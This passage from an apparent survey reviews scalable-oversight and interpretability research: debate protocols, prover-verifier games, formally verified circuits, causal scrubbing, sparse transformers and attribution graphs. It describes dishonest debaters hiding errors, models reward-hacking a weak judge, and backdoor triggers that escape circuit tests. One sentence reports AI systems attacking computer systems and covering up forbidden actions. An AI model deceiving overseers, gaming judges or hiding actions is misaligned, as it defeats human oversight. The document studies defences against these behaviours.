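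The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is always right about the last step. In the example, the critic had to know the true number of primes in each half. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with real people and models. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Having two competing agents choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

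### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, their term for an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, so it has none at all. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the two statements is false. To say which one, they would have to find a factor or at least narrow down where it is, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. If an argument is split step by step into a million claims and one is false, a critic who guesses at every split finds it in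 about one debate in a million.

If the honest debater presents a correct proof that the fast test works, the dishonest one can reply that the proof must contain an error, without saying where. Whichever argument the judge examines, the step at the end of the path will almost always be correct.

The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 is easy to spot because it looks so different from the honest one. But Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for dishonest arguments that works on ordinary physics questions, such as those about icebergs or a ball on a string. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Barnes and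 Christiano found no reliable way to tell the resulting arguments from honest ones.

If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power, which removes much of what the complexity theorem seemed to offer. Experts who are right often can't supply an argument that can be verified this way, because they rely on concepts they trust from long experience. A version that a layperson could follow step by step may be too long for the experts themselves to check. A model that has learned its concepts from data may have the same difficulty.

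### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate* avoids the problem by having the prover write out the whole argument instead of using a tree. The critic names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A hidden error no longer helps the prover, because the critic can go through every step.

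People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that uses probabilities. In their example, the prover reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

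This version needs a stability assumption. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ in every judgement, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some small K. Otherwise, many errors too small for any rater to notice could add up to a different conclusion. The number of judgements grows with K², and even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. The proof is about how the number grows, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

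The greater limitation is that the full argument must be short enough for the debaters to write out, in steps that people could check given enough time. The critic must also accurately predict what people would say about each step.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree of sub-claims again but changes the critic's task. The critic becomes an *estimator*, which only has to give the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the estimate was.

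Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, but gives the argument as a whole no chance. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A critic who had to guess would have missed the error nine times out of ten under the old rules. Under the new rules, the prover gains nothing on average from an error that nobody can find.

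Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that does this well, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. The multiple grows like q·2^(3q) when each claim splits into q sub-claims. For ten sub-claims that is about ten billion, so q has to be very small. The proof gives no practical way to construct the estimator, because its construction uses the true answers, so a good estimator would have to be found through training.

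An estimator could also defeat a correct argument by making every probability slightly too low. To prevent this, the honest prover needs an argument that is *ρ-stable*. In such an argument, if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. That claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its q steps is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be it, then each step has only a 1/q chance of being wrong but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ = q.

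With d levels in the tree, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before the rewards are very informative. In the prime-counting tree, every claim depends on both of its halves, so ρ = 2 and d = 20, and training needs about a million debates, as many as there are leaves to check. Debate saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it suits conclusions drawn from a lot of overlapping evidence but not mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

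If no stable argument exists, the judge may reject a true claim, but the estimator can still defeat false claims. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

Later work still needs some such condition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same property under an older name, fractional block sensitivity. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover for computations that consult human judgement. Such constructions require either that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are corrupted, or that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, which human opinions presumably don't.

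### Training models to write solutions that others can check

These protocols leave open whether training produces arguments that real judges can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people given 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones.

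Their alternative trains two models in turn. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then a larger prover learns to write solutions the verifier accepts, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, which makes it harder to fool.

People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. People got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

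The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and when it had used as much as the prover, it stopped becoming harder to fool. Training also needed the right answers to the problems, which developers won't have for the questions where they most need help.

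Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver only for correctness, then train a second model to translate its solutions into a form that others can check. The solver no longer has to give up accuracy to make its solutions readable, but the translation may have little to do with how the solver found its answer.

### Recent debate experiments

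Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can often question the model. Earlier experiments found that debate beats consultancy when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that people often erred under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage was smaller or absent when judges could see everything.

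In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what determines whether debate helps. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, and scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. The judges could see all the information. For three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule about when a critic helps.

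Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. This is some evidence against the value of long debates in practice, although these debates didn't follow a path down a tree as the theory requires.

Training is a harder test, because models can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths, with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after reaching 72.6%. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the true answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

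This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. The limit also rules out some honest explanations.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people and several models judged debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

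| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved significantly, but individuals ended up only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give. They started below 50% partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change wasn't statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't significant either.

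### Disputes about a network's internals

These experiments were all about answers to questions. No published experiment seems to have had debaters dispute a claim about a network's weights or features in front of a judge. The nearest work concerns image classifiers. Kirchner and colleagues mention a study that applied prover-verifier games to interpreting such classifiers, and *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) has agents exchange arguments to explain a classifier's output.

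For a precise claim, such a debate could be very short. The max-of-four transformer has 2^24 possible inputs. A prover could state how many of them the model gets wrong, and the critic could repeatedly dispute the count for one half of the remaining inputs. After 24 rounds, the judge would run the model on the one input left. However, both sides would first have to run the model on every input, and a prover that can do that could instead give a succinct proof, which needs no critic.

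Debate would add more where the last step needs human judgement, such as whether a feature really represents deception. Whether it works would then depend on how well the argument tolerates mistakes. The claim that a model recognises curves because many neurons each contribute a little can still hold after a few mistakes about individual neurons, so it is probably stable. The claim that a model has no hidden trigger requires every part of the network to be free of one, so a single mistake overturns it. An honest prover would therefore probably struggle to win with a true claim of this kind. The estimator could still defeat a false claim, but people couldn't tell a safe model from one whose trigger neither debater can find.

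Kirchner and colleagues, who train models to write legible solutions, distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets the reader check the answer, however the model reached it. That is enough in mathematics, but a convincing argument about how a network works is evidence only if it ends in facts that the judge can test on the network itself. A debater's honesty doesn't guarantee this. Barnes and Christiano observe that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its belief.

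## Explanations of one output or one behaviour

An explanation can also be short because it covers less. Instead of a whole network, researchers can explain a single output, such as one refused loan, or a single behaviour, such as how a language model closes quotation marks. Some of these explanations come with proofs when the network is small, but researchers have to test explanations of language models by altering part of the network and measuring what changes.

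### Input features that settle the answer

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, explain an output by listing input features that guarantee it. A set S of features is *sufficient* for an input x if the network f gives the same answer whenever those features keep their values:

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every allowed z.

The other features may take any value, or only values close to the original ones, depending on how much the explanation has to cover.

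Suppose a model approves a loan when

2a + b + c − 1.5 > 0,

where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and an applicant has a = b = c = 1. The score is 2.5. If a stays at 1, the score can't fall below 0.5, so {a} is sufficient. {b, c} is sufficient too, because the score is still 0.5 when a falls to 0. But b alone isn't, since a = c = 0 gives −0.5.

Both {a} and {b, c} are correct explanations of the approval, and neither is still sufficient if a feature is removed, but only {a} is as small as possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that, like this one, add up a separate contribution from each feature. The usual search starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, using a solver to check whether the rest are still sufficient. It ends with {b, c} if it tries to drop a first, and with {a} if it tries b and c first.

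This search needs one solver query per feature, or 784 queries for a small image of a handwritten digit, and each query can be as hard as any other question about a ReLU network. Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by first merging similar neurons, as Elboher and colleagues do for certificates. They then restore the neurons step by step, which lets the search drop more features.

Finding a smallest set is even harder. An image with 784 pixels has about 10^236 possible sets. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that for neural networks this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever the response?" Most computer scientists believe that such questions are harder than those in NP. The problem is easier for additive models, where freeing the least harmful features first works. In the loan example, b and c can each lower the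 score by 1 and a can lower it by 2, so freeing b and c uses 2 of the available 2.5 points and leaves {a}.

A looser definition requires only that the answer probably stays the same when the other features vary at random. If they are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, fixing b alone preserves the approval 94% of the time, so {b} would meet a 90% threshold. But an applicant with the same b and a = c = 0 would still be refused.

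The result also depends on how the other features are assumed to vary. Computing the probability exactly means measuring how many settings of those features change the answer, which is generally harder than finding out whether any do, so people usually estimate it by sampling. Bassan and colleagues found that the sets from such methods mostly weren't sufficient in the strict sense. Fixing an extra feature can also make the answer *less* likely to stay the same, so dropping features one at a time may stop at a set that could still be made smaller.

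### Circuits with a proof

A sufficient set identifies the inputs that matter but not how the network uses them. To explain what the network does, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network said to carry out one behaviour. They hold everything outside the circuit at constant values and check that the output stays nearly the same.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this for a whole region of inputs. They join the full network G and the circuit C into one larger network with a shared input, and have the solver α,β-CROWN prove that

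|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where f is the score for the right label and δ is a tolerance. Starting from the last layer, their program drops one part at a time, and leaves it out if the solver can still prove the match. For comparison, they ran the same search with a test on a few sample inputs in place of the proof.

Each circuit in the table covers three images and small changes to them. In the digit task the parts are neurons, and in the other tasks they are filters, which detect small visual patterns. The sizes and times are averages.

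| Task | Parts in network | Parts in tested circuit | Tested circuits that match throughout the region | Parts in proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

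The proved circuits are at most about a quarter larger than the tested ones, but finding them takes thousands of times longer. The average time to find a tested circuit never exceeded about a third of a second.

The percentages are low partly because the standard is strict. A circuit fails if its score differs too much from the network's anywhere in the region, even if the label never changes. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right digit to keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the tested circuits passed.

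Proved circuits also grow with the range of inputs they cover. When each pixel in an image of a digit could change by up to 0.01, they contained about 16 of the 31 neurons. At 0.05, still a modest range, they contained nearly 29, which is almost the whole network.

These circuits are guaranteed to work only when everything outside them is fixed at zero. Hadad and colleagues also found circuits that provably work for any values the other parts could take for inputs in the region, a milder form of the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used. On the photographs, these circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and each took 90 minutes to produce. Circuits that had only passed a test with the other parts set to zeros or averages were about as large, and fewer than half of them met the stricter standard.

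### Ablation and causal scrubbing

Solvers can't handle large language models, so researchers test explanations of them by experiment. The basic experiment is ordinary ablation, which replaces values inside the model without searching for the most harmful replacements. If the model still shows the behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the circuit is enough to produce it. If the behaviour disappears when they ablate only the circuit, the model needs the circuit to produce it.

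Neither result confirms that people have correctly described what the parts of the circuit do. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter experiment called *causal scrubbing*. The explanation must state what each part represents, which implies that some inputs are interchangeable for that part. Researchers then swap the part's activations between those inputs.

Suppose the claim is that a neuron records only whether a text opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Researchers run the model on a line with a double mark, but replace the neuron's activation with its activation on an unrelated line that also has a double mark. If the claim is right, the swap doesn't make the model's answers worse. If the neuron also carries the length of the text, the later layers receive the wrong length, and answers that depend on it get worse. Researchers also use activations from random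 inputs for the parts of the model that are irrelevant according to the explanation.

The damage is usually measured in *loss*, a penalty that is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. One common score is

(loss from guessing − loss after swapping) / (loss from guessing − loss of the intact model).

Guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. If the intact model's loss is 0.05 and swapping raises it to 0.15, the score is (0.69 − 0.15)/(0.69 − 0.05), or 84%. The explanation accounts for most of the behaviour, but readers can't tell from the score what is missing.

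### Models with few connections

Circuits in ordinary language models tend to be large and tangled because each neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

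They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability on the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

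One circuit with just 12 nodes and 9 connections determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it sets the type of the closing mark.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the ablation result alone, because the explanation wasn't built to fit this failure.

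But Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable models.

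*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers study a model already in use by building a more readable copy of it. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's ReLU-type layers using features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. For an 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

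To explain one prompt, researchers add an *error node* wherever the copy differs from the original model, and keep the original's attention patterns fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. An *attribution graph* shows how much each active feature, word and error node contributes to later features and to the answer.

Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. With the default settings, this typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues score the remaining graph for completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Many pruned graphs still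 have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand to get a diagram people can follow.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin", as well as a more direct path. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

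Attribution graphs gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples were selected from these successes.

The graphs' predictions are also only partly accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence. The copy and the original respond fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grow over later layers.

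Some graphs leave out the most interesting step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because its attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it shows "Sally" being copied but not how attention found it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the original work.

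### What a passed test shows

An ablation test covers only the replacement values researchers tried, on the inputs they sampled. In the experiments on image classifiers, most of the tested circuits matched the network on the sample images but differed too much from it on some nearby image. Nobody can run the same comparison on a large language model, so it isn't known how often its tested circuits would fail in this way.

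Several different circuits can also pass. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂.

The circuit {v₁} gives the right output on every input, and so does {v₂, v₄}, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Swapping v₂ for v₃ or v₄ for v₅ gives three more. Each of these five circuits needs all its parts, and a proof that each matches the network on every input wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The smallest one suggests that the network copies x₂. That describes the output correctly but ignores four active parts that cancel out.

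More demanding tests can rule out some candidates. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits mainly by freezing activations at their averages, but they consider some form of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that predict new observations and are hard to adjust to fit whatever happens. The prediction about long lists meets the first of these two standards. A diagram does less well on the second if people group and label its features after seeing the result, although Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before running the experiments.

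### The unexplained remainder

For safety, the size of the unexplained part matters less than what it could contain. Suppose part of a model has zero activation unless the prompt contains a trigger. When the trigger appears, this part causes harmful behaviour. Its average activation on ordinary text is almost zero, so fixing it at that average does no measurable damage to the model's performance on such text. A search for the smallest circuit would therefore discard it. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and removing this part changes the loss on that prompt by 5, the average loss changes by 0.000005.

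An attribution graph for an ordinary prompt wouldn't include this part either, because the graph shows only active features. Error nodes can hide a mechanism even while it is active. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. People most need an explanation of a safety mechanism on unusual prompts like this one, where the readable copy is also likely to be least accurate.

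Partial explanations are therefore much better evidence that something is present in a model than that something is absent. The experiment with Texas and California is good evidence that the model used a representation of Texas, but no number of such experiments could rule out that something else in the model could produce a dangerous answer.

### The case for partial explanations

Two of the leading interpretability teams now aim mainly for partial explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress with experiments. *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), by Lindsey, describes a similar shift by Anthropic's interpretability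 team, whose main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Such an investigation only has to explain an event that has already happened, so it can identify the cause even if most of the model is still not understood.

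Some newer tools explain even less than attribution graphs. Anthropic's *J-lens* reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, without tracing how the model computed them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary results from an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. People can investigate further if such a tool detects a hidden plan, but the tool may also miss a plan that the model has.

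Gao and colleagues suggest a compromise between a full explanation and a simple readout. Developers could train a sparse model to match an ordinary one only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. So far they have linked sparse and ordinary models only for simple behaviours. In one experiment, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and carried the change over to an ordinary four-layer model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. Deception is far harder to define than a quotation mark, and a model that deceives only in unusual situations might not do so on the developers' chosen tasks.

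The pragmatic case doesn't depend on full explanations being impossible. Lindsey's main reason for the change is the urgency of safety work, so the change is only weak evidence about what a longer effort could achieve. Gao and colleagues still hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, though they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
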